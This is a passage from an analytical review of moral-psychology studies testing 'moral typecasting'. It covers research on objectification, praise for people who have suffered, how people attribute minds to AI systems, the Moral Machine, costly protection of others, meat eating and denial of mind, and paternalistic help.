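Two years later, Gray and different collaborators reported something very like typecasting in how people see those who have played no moral role. Many philosophers and psychologists had argued that when people focus on someone's body, they see less of a mind there, which is called objectification. In *More Than a Body* (2011), Gray, Knobe and colleagues proposed instead that people see a different kind of mind, with less agency and more experience. They think people divide a person into a reasoning part and a bodily part, and that the bodily part includes pain, appetite and passion.

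In the first four of their six experiments, they tested whether attention to the body changes perceived agency and experience in opposite directions.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Photo with upper body / face only | 2.90 / 3.23 | 3.65 / 3.38 |
| 2 | 28 | Woman first judged on attractiveness / professionalism | −0.11 / 0.13 | 0.07 / −0.19 |
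| 3 | 527 | Naked portrait / clothed portrait | 2.92 / 3.26 | 3.28 / 3.18 |
| 4 | 66 | Sexual pose / clothed | 2.58 / 2.92 | 3.45 / 2.91 |

Experiments 1, 3 and 4 used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as capable as the average person. In Experiment 2, participants compared pairs of women on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Experiment 1 used photos of a student, Erin or Aaron, and Experiment 3 used photos of male and female adult film actors with matching poses and lighting. Experiment 4 also included a naked picture without a sexual pose. Its ratings fell between those of the other two pictures on both measures but did not differ significantly from either.

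The effect goes in the same direction every time, as typecasting would suggest. If people simply saw less mind in someone whose body was on display, they should have attributed less experience to that person as well as less agency.

But in Experiment 3, by far the largest, nakedness lowered perceived agency by 0.34 and raised perceived experience by only 0.10, so people saw less mind overall in the naked actors. "Acting morally" was also one of the agency items in all four experiments, so some participants may have given lower agency scores because they had a low opinion of people who pose naked, even if they thought nudity had no bearing on anyone's ability to plan.

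Experiment 5 measured judgments of responsibility and harm directly. Eighty-three people read short descriptions of two men. Michael had double-jointed wrists, type A+ blood and a heart that beat about 80 times a minute. Jeffrey remembered names by associating other words with them, and made a mental map when he drove somewhere new. In one scenario both men walked out of a restaurant without paying, and in another a mugger attacked them both. Participants judged which man deserved more blame and which suffered more harm. The scale ran from −2.5 (definitely Michael) to 2.5 (definitely Jeffrey), with no option to choose neither.

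On average they blamed Jeffrey more, by 0.34, and thought Michael suffered more, by 0.42. Both shifts are statistically significant and amount to about a third of a standard deviation. Nothing in the descriptions concerns morality, and both men behave identically in the restaurant. This is the best evidence that a person can look more like a patient without anyone casting him in a moral role.

It is less clear that low ability caused this result. The description of Michael doesn't mention his mind, so readers aren't told that he is bad with names or gets lost. Someone who has just read about a man's wrists and pulse may find it easier to imagine a mugger hurting him, and may also think double-jointed wrists are easy to injure. The experiment would be a better test of ability if both descriptions included the same bodily details, but one man remembered names and the other forgot them.

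In Experiment 6, Gray and colleagues measured behavior. Each participant assigned tasks to a partner in another room, who was secretly working with the researchers. Before starting, participants saw a photograph of the partner, a man who was either wearing a shirt or bare-chested. On 40 occasions, one of the two available tasks was an uncomfortable electric shock to the wrist, which participants had already tried themselves. Among the 35 people analyzed, those who saw the bare-chested man chose to shock him 8.0 times on average, compared with 13.7 times for those who saw him in a shirt. Participants did not like or respect the man significantly more when he was bare-chested.

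In this small sample, people were willing to give a stranger fewer shocks when his chest was bare. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one shock to nearly eleven. But the researchers had told participants to give as many shocks as would be safe, judging by their impression of the partner. As with the pain tablets in Gray and Wegner's Study 7, the task therefore largely measured how much participants thought the man could take, rather than how much his pain mattered to them. Gray and colleagues also didn't ask how well participants thought he could plan or control himself, so we can't tell whether lower perceived agency contributed to the difference.

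Earlier studies often found the opposite. *More Than a Body* itself cites research in which a focus on appearance reduced perceived sensitivity to pain and even moral status. *The human-object divide in sexual objectification* describes several studies in which people associated objectified women with fewer human characteristics or saw less mind in them. In some, they rated the women as less capable and also less trustworthy and friendly. These results fit the mental-status view much better.

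Gray and colleagues suggest that hostility may explain the difference. In one brain-imaging study, only men with hostile sexist attitudes showed less activity in areas involved in thinking about minds when they looked at sexualized women. If so, people may see a less rational person as either sensitive or barely human, depending on whether they are well disposed toward her. Low agency would then have no fixed effect on protection, which is roughly what the conditional view holds.

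Gray and colleagues call their result a general version of moral typecasting, which is hard to reconcile with Study 4a, where general agency made no detectable difference. They can both be right if the effect comes from attention to the body. A participant who looks at bare skin would think more about touch, cold and pain, and less about plans. Perceived experience would then rise and perceived agency would fall, without either affecting the other. On that explanation, a weak mind would not look more sensitive unless something also drew attention to the body.

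In these experiments, too, people who saw more of one capacity in someone didn't always see less of the other. In Experiment 3, participants saw more agency and more experience in an actor when they found him or her more attractive.

### Praise for people who have suffered

Typecasting should also work in reverse, so that someone whom others have hurt seems like less of an agent. Gray and Wegner's evidence for this is mostly about blame. For example, people blamed a man less if his rival had framed him. But many other theories also predict that people will excuse a victim. Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021) point out in *Good deeds and hard knocks* that praise is a better test. If suffering makes someone seem like less of an agent, people should give her less credit for good deeds as well as less blame for bad ones.

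A rival to moral typecasting, called handicapping, is that people may think abuse or neglect in childhood makes it harder to be good to others later. Someone who manages it anyway has achieved more and so deserves more praise. Both ideas predict less blame for a victim who does wrong, so we can't use findings about blame to decide between them. A third possibility is that people ignore a person's past and praise only the deed.

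In one study, 348 Americans read about Jane, who regularly gives up her subway seat to an elderly person, picks up a stranger's spilled groceries or helps a homeless person. In one version, her readiness to help came from a childhood of abuse and neglect, and in another from a childhood with loving parents. Participants praised Jane more after the bad childhood than after the good one (d = 0.45). The researchers found a similar difference in a second study of 400 people (d = 0.39).

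Comparing the two childhoods isn't an entirely fair test of typecasting. In dyadic theory, someone who receives help is as much a patient as someone who suffers harm, so loving parents might also make Jane seem like less of an agent. The third study, with 226 people, avoids this problem because it compared a history of adversity with no information about the past. People again judged good deeds more favorably when the person doing them had been through adversity, so the results fit handicapping better than typecasting.

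A defender of typecasting might reply that kindness after a terrible childhood takes self-control, and that self-control is a form of agency. But then Jane's suffering makes her both more of a patient and more of an agent, and Robbins and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the idea of typecasting.

None of this measures how easily people think Jane can be hurt, and the mental-status and conditional views make no clear prediction about praise. The findings still weaken the supposed trade-off that the typecasting view of weaker minds depends on, because people can apparently see someone as a victim without thinking any less of what she does.

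Robbins and colleagues also cite a 1970 experiment on low ability itself, in which Weiner and Kukla had participants reward and punish imaginary schoolchildren. Participants gave children of low ability larger rewards for success and smaller punishments for failure than they gave abler children. This treatment is generous, but it doesn't involve seeing the child as passive or fragile. The result also shows why studies need to ask about responsibility and praise separately. Someone may think that Matthew was less responsible than another man for defusing a bomb, yet admire him more for doing it.

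### How people judge the minds of machines

Researchers can believably describe a machine with almost any combination of abilities, which is much harder to do with a person. The studies below measure what people think about machines, not what machines can feel or how they would judge people.

Ladak and colleagues surveyed people about fourteen AI systems, using scales from 0 to 100. Each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 0.43 points more moral patiency, and each extra point of perceived agency with 0.20 points more. If people thought two systems were equally able to feel but rated one 30 points higher in agency, that system would score about 6 points higher in moral patiency.

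More agency went with more moral patiency, as the mental-status view predicts. The typecasting view predicts the reverse, and the strict conditional view predicts no relationship once people's ratings of feeling are taken into account, so both fail here. The strict conditional view also failed when Sytsma and Machery's participants gave more protection to intelligent aliens.

Of the fourteen systems, people saw the least agency in Jennie, a robotic puppy, and gave it the most moral patiency. That fits typecasting, but they also rated Jennie highest on experience, the ability to feel. The Roomba vacuum cleaner also scored low on agency, but people rated it lowest on both experience and moral patiency. Its low agency doesn't seem to have raised its moral patiency.

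The ratings of moral agency don't support typecasting either. People held a Tesla self-driving car more responsible than any other system, yet it ranked fourth out of fourteen in moral patiency. The Roomba ranked last in both agency and patiency. Ladak and colleagues note that the four systems with the highest moral patiency all have physical bodies, which fits the idea that having a body makes people more concerned for a system.

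Low ability alone is a poor guide to how much moral patiency people see in something, as two other entities in the survey show. People saw almost no agency or experience in either a rock or a river, but they gave the rock very little moral patiency and the river a lot. Perhaps they were thinking of the fish in the river, or of the people who drink its water.

These are correlations based on two-sentence descriptions and two questions per quality. Participants who feel warmly about a robot may rate everything about it more highly. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same fictional assistant, Corion. Their four experiments included 2,702 U.S. adults.

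In every version, Corion could do calculations, solve problems and find information. In the autonomous version, it could also turn itself on at any time and choose its own goals, and it once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until someone turned it on. The versions also differed in sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. The sentient Corion took intense pleasure in a cool breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

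The first experiment described only Corion's autonomy and left participants to guess whether it could feel. Those who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas typecasting predicts a lower rating. They also agreed more that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment (d = 0.44 on the main measure).

Two further experiments varied both autonomy and sentience to test whether autonomy matters once people know whether Corion can feel. People gave Corion the least moral consideration when it had neither quality. Autonomy and sentience each raised moral consideration, though both effects were small. But people did not reliably give Corion more consideration when it had both qualities than when it had sentience alone. Autonomy mattered mainly when people had read that Corion felt nothing, so the conditional view is about right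 for a machine that can feel but wrong for one that can't.

Sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across all outcomes (d = 0.90 vs. 0.70), but that average includes ratings of Corion's mind, which followed almost directly from how Corion was described. The evidence on moral consideration alone is more mixed. When Pauketat and colleagues varied one quality at a time, autonomy had the larger effect on how people thought AI should be treated, and in the largest experiment the two effects were about equal.

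Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. On the conditional view, greater perceived danger should reduce concern, but moral consideration rose. The experiments measured a vague sense of threat from AI in general, and a machine that had attacked someone might lose more moral consideration.

Two features of the study limit what these results show. The moral questions were about robots and AI systems in general, though participants had read about only one. Participants had also just read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. This made Corion a victim in every version, and being made to work late may seem worse for a being with goals of its own.

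The results may also be specific to machines. People doubt that a machine has any feelings, so signs that it plans and chooses can serve as evidence that it does. Ladak and colleagues' figures fit this idea, since each extra point of agency was associated with about 0.25 more points of moral patiency for AI systems and 0.13 for everything else. People already believe that a man who forgets names and gets lost can feel pain, so they don't need this kind of evidence for him. He may therefore keep the protection that a machine would lose for the same failings, but he wouldn't necessarily gain more.

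## When protecting the vulnerable is costly or conflicts with other interests

A person can believe that lambs feel pain and are easy to hurt, and still eat lamb. Most of the evidence so far has concerned beliefs of this kind. But on the typecasting view of weaker minds, people will protect whoever looks vulnerable, so supporting it also requires evidence that they do so when it means giving up money or a meal they enjoy.

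Researchers have measured people's responses to vulnerability in four ways, some of which ask more of participants than others. Participants may only have to rate how much something would hurt, such as the spilled coffee in Gray and Wegner's study. They may report sympathy, which Batson and colleagues found was stronger for an injured child or puppy than for an injured student. They may make a hypothetical choice, such as how to divide pain-causing tablets. Or they may have to give something up themselves. The participants who gave fewer electric shocks to a bare-chested man gave up nothing by sparing him.

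### Sympathy for a beaten dog

In *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?* (Levin, Arluke and Irvine, 2017), 256 undergraduates read a made-up news report about a brutal beating. The victim was a one-year-old infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. According to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, the students then rated how strongly they felt 16 emotions toward the victim. Six of these, including feeling sympathetic, tender and moved, made up the empathy score.

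Students felt the most empathy for the infant, and more for the puppy and the grown dog than for the adult human. Age affected empathy for human victims but not for dogs, as we would expect from typecasting. Humans become responsible for what they do as they grow up, while hardly anyone holds a dog responsible at any age.

Levin and colleagues explain the result similarly. According to Faunalytics, they suggest that students saw the adult as "responsible for and capable of removing themselves from the abusive situation". This explanation is plausible, but the empathy scores can't confirm it. Students may instead be more used to reports of violence against adults. They also didn't have to choose between the dog and the man.

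### A self-driving car with failed brakes

Millions of people have faced roughly that choice on a website called the Moral Machine. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. The researchers collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

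Visitors were most likely to spare babies, girls, boys and pregnant women. Their three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the elderly, so in a straight choice between the two, the young survived about three times out of four.

The results for children fit the typecasting view, but many others don't. Old people are often frail and dogs depend on humans for almost everything, yet both ranked near the bottom. Visitors also tended to save executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, though these preferences were weaker. Criminals ranked below dogs and just above cats, as the conditional view would predict because criminals are harmful.

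Babies, old people and dogs can all look helpless, so visitors who wanted to protect the vulnerable should have spared all three. Visitors who wanted to save as many future years of human life as possible would have spared babies, let old people die before younger adults, and let dogs die before any human, which is much closer to the actual results. Doctors ranked just after pregnant women, which suggests that visitors also considered how useful people are to others.

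Students felt more for a beaten dog than for a beaten adult, but Moral Machine visitors usually let the dog die. The two studies' samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, and a beating is a different harm from a fatal crash. Students in Myers and colleagues' study leaned toward calling torture worse than killing when the victim had little agency, so people might protect a dog from pain more readily than from death. A typecasting theorist could also fairly argue that the victims' sensitivity to pain hardly matters in the crash scenarios, because everyone who is hit dies.

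The visitors were self-selected, and the crash scenarios gave them no way to say that two lives count equally, although an optional page afterwards did. Their preferences varied by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a group of largely Latin American countries.

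Official rules need not follow these preferences. Awad and colleagues note that in 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving put human life above animal life, but said that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Under that rule, a child gets no extra protection for seeming vulnerable. The rule resembles the threshold account of moral status, on which every human counts the same.

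Other research suggests that species matters even when mental ability is equal. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues reported in 2021 that people were more willing to harm a few animals to save a larger number than to do the same with humans. In 2022 they reported that most people still prioritized a human over an animal with equal mental capacities. People commonly think it is wrong to sacrifice an innocent human, even for a good cause, but they can feel sorry for an animal without giving it that protection.

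### Paying to stop a shock

All these choices were hypothetical. But in *Moral Chivalry*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) gave 57 volunteers in Britain £20 each and told them they could receive up to ten times whatever they kept. In each of 20 rounds, another person was due to receive a painful but harmless electric shock. Participants could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 stopped it. They then watched a video of the person's reaction. This person was a man for some participants and a woman for others.

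Participants kept an average of £12.54 when the person they could protect was a man and £8.76 when the person was a woman. They paid about 37 pence per shock to protect the man and 56 pence to protect the woman. The difference is large (d = 0.82), but the sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the £3.78 gap is wide, from about £1.30 to £6.30. FeldmanHall and colleagues found the same pattern in an online version.

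This is the best evidence here that people will pay to protect someone they consider vulnerable. In a separate survey, people said that society sees women as less able than men to tolerate pain, and that it is more unfair to hurt a woman. Liking doesn't seem to explain the result, since independent raters found the man more attractive and approachable. But there was only one man and one woman, so another difference between them could have affected the payments, even though the researchers had matched how much pain they appeared to be in.

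The study also shows why it matters to keep the four measures separate. When 50 people had to choose whether to push a man or a woman off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, 88% chose the man. Another 152 people each read about only one bystander and rated, on a ten-point scale, how willing they were to push. The average was 3.3 for a man and 3.0 for a woman, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average was highest, at 4.3, when the story didn't mention the bystander's sex. As in Gray and Wegner's pretests, an effect that was clear when people compared two individuals was much harder to detect when they judged one at a time.

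Feelings didn't match the payments either. People who read a hypothetical version of the shock task found it equally upsetting whether the victim was a man, a woman or someone of unstated sex. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that social norms probably explain the extra protection for women. A participant may pay more for a woman because he thinks a decent person would, without feeling any sorrier for her. Studies that measure only sympathy may therefore miss differences in how much people protect others.

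Neither person in the videos had a weak mind, and a stereotype of women as helpless is little evidence of how people treat someone who can't plan or remember. A more direct test would use the same task with a person who has severe memory loss but is known to feel pain as much as anyone else. If participants paid more to protect that person, low agency would be making them more willing to protect someone at their own expense.

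Participants protected even the woman only partly. They kept about 44% of the money on average, knowing that every pound they kept meant more pain for her.

### Expecting to eat the animal

In the shock task, participants had a financial reason to harm someone, but the study didn't test whether the money changed what they believed about that person's mind. Researchers have tested a similar question with meat. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) argued that people who like animals and like eating them can ease the conflict by deciding that the animals have less of a mind.

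In the first study, students rated the mental capacities of 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). This could mean that people avoid eating animals they think have minds, or that they see less mind in the animals they already eat.

The third study tested the second possibility. Students rated a cow or a sheep on capacities such as pain, fear, planning and reasoning, then did an unrelated task for about 20 minutes. To continue, they had to agree to eat whatever the researchers gave them, including meat. Eight refused, leaving 120. These students then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and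 the others expected an apple. While the experimenters fetched plates, the students rated the animal whose meat was on the table.

Students who expected an apple hardly changed their average mind rating (from 4.40 to 4.38 on a seven-point scale), while those who expected meat lowered theirs from 4.31 to 4.03. Both groups had just written the same essay, so new information doesn't explain the difference. Students who lowered their ratings more also reported slightly fewer negative feelings, which is consistent with the lower rating easing their discomfort.

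Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment exactly, but there is more evidence on a simpler version. In the second study, meat eaters rated one animal that would go on grazing and another that was on its way to a slaughterhouse. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated that study with 959 people and found a somewhat smaller effect. Both the original and the replication presented the grazing animal first, so people might have rated the other animal lower simply because it came second.

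Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024, *Meating of the Minds*) dealt with this problem in the first of two further studies by varying the order. They also had participants choose a meat dish to cook the following week. In their second study, some participants saw a picture of the slaughter and others only read about it.

| Study | People | Mind rating, animal unharmed | Mind rating, animal slaughtered for meat | d |
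|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.40 |
| Exact replication | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.30 |
| Varied order, slaughter pictured | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.15 |
| Second follow-up, slaughter pictured | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.16 |
| Second follow-up, slaughter in text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

The last of these differences is not statistically significant, but it also doesn't differ reliably from the one above it. In the second follow-up, people who were more committed to eating meat lowered their ratings more, as the theory predicts, but this pattern did not appear in the first follow-up. Overall, people seem to see slightly less mind in an animal when they are reminded of its slaughter.

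The ratings also average thinking and feeling together. According to typecasting, a person who wants to hurt a cow with a clear conscience could see it as more of an agent, perhaps as a stubborn beast that can look after itself. People instead lowered the cow's rating across a list that included both pain and planning. Separate results for thinking and feeling would show whether they mainly doubted that the cow suffers.

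People can also lower a victim's moral standing more directly. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts before answering questions about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered the cow's perceived capacity to suffer, but only indirectly.

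### How much a changed belief can explain

The symbols from the analysis of the pain tablets help to show what an interest can change. There, s was the pain that a person is thought to feel, and w was the weight that someone else gives to each unit of it. Let B be the benefit of harming that person, measured in the same units. Someone will then refuse to do the harm if:

w × s > B

An interest can outweigh protection simply because B is large. The meat studies suggest that an interest can also lower s, and the dried-beef study suggests that it can lower w.

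Suppose w is 1, s is 4 and B is 3, so that a person refuses. The students who expected meat lowered their mind ratings by about 6%. If s fell by the same proportion, to about 3.74, the person would still refuse. A change of this size would affect only people who were already nearly undecided. The example is rough, since ratings on a seven-point scale aren't true quantities of pain, but it suggests that a temporary loss of perceived mind can't be the main reason people eat meat.

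The experiment also supports this, since all 120 students had agreed to eat meat before any of them lowered their ratings. Bastian and colleagues accept that many meat eaters feel no conflict when they eat a steak, and suggest that years of eating meat may gradually change how people see the animals. If so, the experiments would show only a small part of the process.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that participants who generally saw more mind in animals felt worse about eating them (0.25) but were barely less willing to do it (−0.06). Differences in perceived mind between animals did help predict which ones people would eat.

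### Calves and appetite

Baby animals should be the most likely to evoke sympathy, because they look vulnerable and people already feel tender toward them. In *Baby animals and appetite for meat* (2018), Jared Piazza, Neil McLatchie and Cecilie Olesen tested whether this sympathy puts people off meat. In a preliminary study, people found photographs of baby farm animals cuter and more vulnerable than those of adults, and felt more tenderness and warmth toward them. These responses also predicted moral attitudes toward the animals after the researchers had accounted for how intelligent and harmful the animals seemed.

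In the first main study, 168 American meat eaters saw a photograph of a cooked dish below a picture of a calf, a bull, a baby kangaroo or an adult kangaroo. The dish was always the same, but participants read that the meat came from the animal in the picture. They rated how appetizing the dish looked and how cute the animal was, both from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Cuteness of the animal | Appeal of the meat |
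|---|---|---|
| Baby / adult | 85 / 49 | 53 / 58 |
| Kangaroo / cattle | 75 / 60 | 40 / 73 |

The baby animals scored 37 points higher on cuteness, but their meat scored only about 5 points lower on appeal, a difference that could be due to chance. Unfamiliarity had a much larger effect, with participants finding the same dish 33 points less appetizing when they thought it was kangaroo. Reluctance to eat baby kangaroo therefore probably had more to do with taste than with concern for the baby.

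Lancaster University's *Seeing baby animals reduces appetite for meat, especially for women* reports considerable evidence across all three main studies that pictures of baby animals temporarily reduce women's appetite for meat, and less evidence for men. In one study, men rated the meat about the same whether it came from a baby or an adult. Women seemed to find meat from a baby less appetizing, but the evidence in that study was weak. Both sexes found the babies cute and vulnerable and felt tenderness toward them, so men could have these feelings without wanting the meat much less.

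The first study had participants rate their appetite, but nobody had to turn down a meal. A woman who finds veal less appealing for a few minutes may still buy it the next day. She may also find it unpleasant to think about a calf while looking at dinner, without having a view on whether it is acceptable to kill one.

### What typecasting theorists could reply

Typecasting theorists would probably say that the meat studies support their theory. If people didn't care about moral patients, they would have no reason to play down an animal's mind before eating it. Jacobs and colleagues describe the process as a denial of the animals' minds "and therefore their status as moral patients". This denial also fits Schein and Gray's later theory, in which an act seems wrong partly because it damages a vulnerable patient, so someone who no longer sees the animal as a patient will see less wrong in eating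 it.

Typecasting predicts who will seem easy to hurt, but arguably not how much people will give up to protect them. A person can accept that a calf is easy to hurt and still care more about eating it. Participants in the shock task paid more to protect the woman, but still kept nearly half the money.

This is a reasonable defense of typecasting as a theory of how people see others, but it leaves a much more modest claim about weaker minds, that looking vulnerable makes people more reluctant to cause harm when little else is at stake. It also requires accepting that people can stop seeing another being as a patient when they have something to gain. A man can object when others say he hardly feels pain, and he may persuade them, but a cow, an infant or a man with severe dementia has to rely on someone else to object.

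## What protection can leave out: choice, respect and psychological needs

*The Paradox of Helping*, in Behavioral Scientist, compares a homeless person who asks a passer-by for a few dollars to buy lunch with a friend who makes the same request. It suggests that people may treat the two differently because they doubt that the homeless person would spend the money wisely. Someone who gives the friend cash and the homeless person part of a sandwich helps both of them eat, but lets only the friend choose the food.

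Even if people protect those with weaker minds, it also matters whether it is good to be seen as a patient who needs protection. Matthew, in Gray and Wegner's Study 1b, is a man with an intellectual disability. People who see him as a patient, and so as less of an agent, may also see less point in asking him what he wants.

Protecting someone's welfare means trying to make their life go well, while respecting their choice means letting them decide, even if they choose badly. The two usually lead to the same action, because most people want their lives to go well and know a good deal about how to achieve that. Protection and respect conflict when helpers think they know better than the person they are helping.

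### Help with and without restrictions

Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, tested whether people prefer more restrictive help for those who seem less able to plan and exercise self-control. They call help paternalistic if it limits the recipient's choices, as a food parcel does compared with cash.

In their second experiment, 202 Americans read about an African country referred to as Nia. Some read that 14% of its people were illiterate and others that 86% were literate, along with similar statistics framed the same way. The description also made the country's need for money seem either desperate or modest. Participants then divided a 25-cent bonus between themselves and two charities. The researchers used the Red Cross as the restrictive charity, while GiveDirectly gives poor people cash to spend as they like.

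On average, GiveDirectly received about 2 cents more than the Red Cross when the statistics made the people of Nia seem capable, and about 1 cent less when they made them seem less capable. The total that participants gave away depended on need (10 cents versus 7) but hardly on capability (9 cents versus 8). So people who seemed less capable received about as much help as those who seemed more capable, but with more restrictions. These sums are tiny, and the sample may have been too small to detect a difference of a few cents in the total.

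This result would be a problem for both the typecasting view and the mental-status view if it held for larger sums. Others were neither more nor less generous to the people of Nia because of their low ability, as the conditional view predicts, but did give them less control over how to use what they received.

In the third experiment, 518 visitors to a Chicago museum voted over a holiday season on which of two charities should receive $1,000 from a donor. GiveDirectly won 46% of the votes after a recording that described poor people in Kenya and Uganda as smart and ambitious entrepreneurs, and 38% after one that described them as illiterate, resigned and living in dirty huts with their animals. The other votes went to Oxfam, which would buy whatever goods it thought best. The recordings also mentioned different needs, so voters might reasonably have chosen food for the hungry and cash for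 someone starting a business. Schroeder and colleagues found little sign of this reasoning in voters' stated reasons, but few voters mentioned needs at all.

In four further experiments, people chose between pairs of policies, such as a ban on fatty restaurant meals and a rule requiring restaurants to print calorie counts. They picked the policy they thought would be more effective for themselves, for an average adult or, in two experiments, for an average middle school student. The table gives the share of choices that went to the more restrictive policy.

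| Experiment | Participants | For oneself | For another adult | For a middle school student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | 162 | 35% | 47% | not asked |
| 4b | 98 | 32% | 52% | not asked |
| 5a | 288 | 28% | 39% | 65% |
| 5b | 150 | 47% | 51% | 73% |

Participants consistently thought that restrictions would work better for other adults than for themselves, and better still for children. In Experiments 5a and 5b, the gap in expected effectiveness between oneself and another adult was 29% and 16%, respectively, of the gap between oneself and a child. Participants therefore treated other adults slightly like children.

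Participants also rated themselves as more capable than other adults, which Schroeder and colleagues think explains much of the difference. The evidence for this is mixed. Perceived capability accounted for a significant part of the gap between self and others in Experiments 4a and 5a, but not in 4b or 5b. In 5b, it did help explain why people chose more restrictions for children than for other adults.

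Some of the policies also protect other people, so a gun ban or mandatory vaccination can appeal to someone who doesn't want to control other people's lives. More importantly, participants judged what would be effective, which is a question about welfare. A person can believe that banning fatty meals would make his neighbor healthier and still think that the neighbor's dinner is none of his business. The experiments don't measure how many participants would have made that distinction.

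Restrictive help can also affect how people see those who receive it. In the last experiment, 210 Americans read about two refugee families, one given cash and the other given food and shelter chosen by aid workers. They rated the family without a choice as less mentally capable (4.58 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). Schroeder and colleagues suggest that restrictive help may therefore lead to more restrictive help. However, participants had read that a staff member assessed each family and determined the most effective kind of aid, so they could reasonably have assumed that the staff member had noticed something about the family given food and shelter.

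### Which needs people recognize

To protect someone's welfare, a helper has to know what that person needs. Schroeder and Epley (2020), in *Demeaning*, asked whether people underestimate psychological needs, such as self-esteem, meaning and freedom of choice, in those who seem to have weaker minds. They compared psychological needs with physical needs (food, drink and sleep) and with an intermediate group, safety and belonging.

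In one study, 202 people compared how much each need mattered to themselves and to seven others. The scale ran from −3 to 3, and positive scores meant they thought the need mattered more to themselves. For psychological needs, the average score was 1.52 compared with a chimpanzee, 0.89 with a drug addict, 0.54 with a homeless person and 0.02 with a lawyer. Participants rated these needs as somewhat more important to themselves than even to their closest friend (0.33).

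The result for children is the most relevant to typecasting. Participants thought safety and belonging mattered more to a child than to themselves (−0.20), but psychological needs mattered much less (0.89, the same as for a drug addict). So people can recognize that a child needs love and security while thinking that independence matters little to that child.

This may well be accurate for a young child, who has little interest in realizing her potential. The scale measures how important people think a need is to someone, not how much weight they think it deserves. To show that people misjudge others' needs, Schroeder and Epley needed to compare people's beliefs with what those others reported about themselves.

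Donors at a Christmas event run by a charity for people in poverty and unemployment underestimated how much psychological needs mattered to recipients. On a scale from 1 to 10, they guessed that food would matter most to recipients (8.84), then feeling loved (8.11), then meaning and purpose (6.81). Recipients rated all three as about equally important, and so did donors when they rated their own needs. Only 36 donors and 75 recipients completed these ratings. In a further study, 107 students also underestimated how much psychological needs mattered to homeless people, compared with what 101 homeless people reported and which of two assistance programs they chose.

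Schroeder and Epley point out that even very poor people care about self-esteem and purpose. They took their categories from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which suggests that hungry people care about food first, but they note that research has not supported his ordering.

The gifts at the event also differed from what recipients wanted. Among the 22 recipients who reported both the gift they received and their ideal gift, 77% had received food and none had received cash or an equivalent, such as a gift card. But 82% named cash or an equivalent as their ideal gift, and only 9% named food.

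The donors' answers don't strongly support misjudged needs as the explanation for their gifts. Their beliefs about recipients' needs did not significantly predict what they gave, although only 19 donors had brought a gift. Many also knew that recipients would prefer money. Of the 15 donors who answered both questions, 60% named cash or an equivalent as the ideal gift and 20% had given it. Custom or convenience may have mattered more than any belief about recipients' minds. A wish for cash also may not reflect a psychological need, since people can use cash to buy food.

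In a study of 305 business students, participants rated psychological needs as 0.78 points more important to themselves than to an average classmate, but only 0.28 points more important to themselves than to a close friend. Schroeder and Epley think the gap is smaller for friends because friends tell each other what is on their minds. If so, people who can't easily speak for themselves, and who often depend most on other people's care, are the most likely to have these needs overlooked.

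### Doctors and their patients

In *Doctors are seen as Godlike*, Goranson, Sheeran and colleagues (2020) had 681 Americans rank twelve characters on four thinking capacities (planning, self-control, memory and thought) and four feeling capacities (fear, pain, embarrassment and hunger). Judging from the averages below, scores ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores meaning more of the capacity.

| Character | Agency | Experience |
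|---|---|---|
| God | 7.72 | 2.05 |
| Doctors | 7.68 | 4.97 |
| Nurse | 6.76 | 5.48 |
| Factory worker and bank teller | 5.52 | 5.90 |
| Patients with cancer, asthma or a heart attack | 4.07 | 6.89 |
| Ten-year-old girl | 3.67 | 8.32 |

Participants ranked the medical patients well below the two workers on agency, and only a little above a ten-year-old, even though asthma doesn't impair planning or memory. They also ranked the patients as more able to feel. Typecasting predicts this trade-off, which appeared here in adults whose diagnoses imply no lack of intelligence. Goranson and colleagues suggest that it could help explain why patients report paternalistic treatment.

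There are other possible explanations. Participants may have thought that cancer treatment clouds the mind, or that a man who has had a heart attack lacked the self-control to eat properly. Ranking also exaggerates small differences, because someone who thinks all the adults feel pain equally still has to put one of them last.

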